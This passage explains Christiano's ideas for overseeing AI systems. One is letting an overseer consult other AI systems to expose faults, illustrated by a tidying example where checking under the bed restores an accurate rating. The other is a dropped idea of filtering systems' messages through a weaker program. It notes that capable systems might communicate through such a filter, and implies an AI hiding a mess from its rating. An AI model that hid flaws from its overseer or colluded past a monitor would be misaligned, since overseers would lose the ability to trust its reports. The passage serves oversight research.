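Christiano's main answer was to let the overseer consult other AI systems, which could look for faults in a proposed action. In the tidying example, an assistant that looked under the bed and reported what it found would restore the rating of −3. He also once suggested passing the main systems' messages through a slightly less intelligent program before the overseer saw them. He later dropped the idea because more capable systems might find ways to communicate through the filter, and its limited intelligence would then guarantee little.
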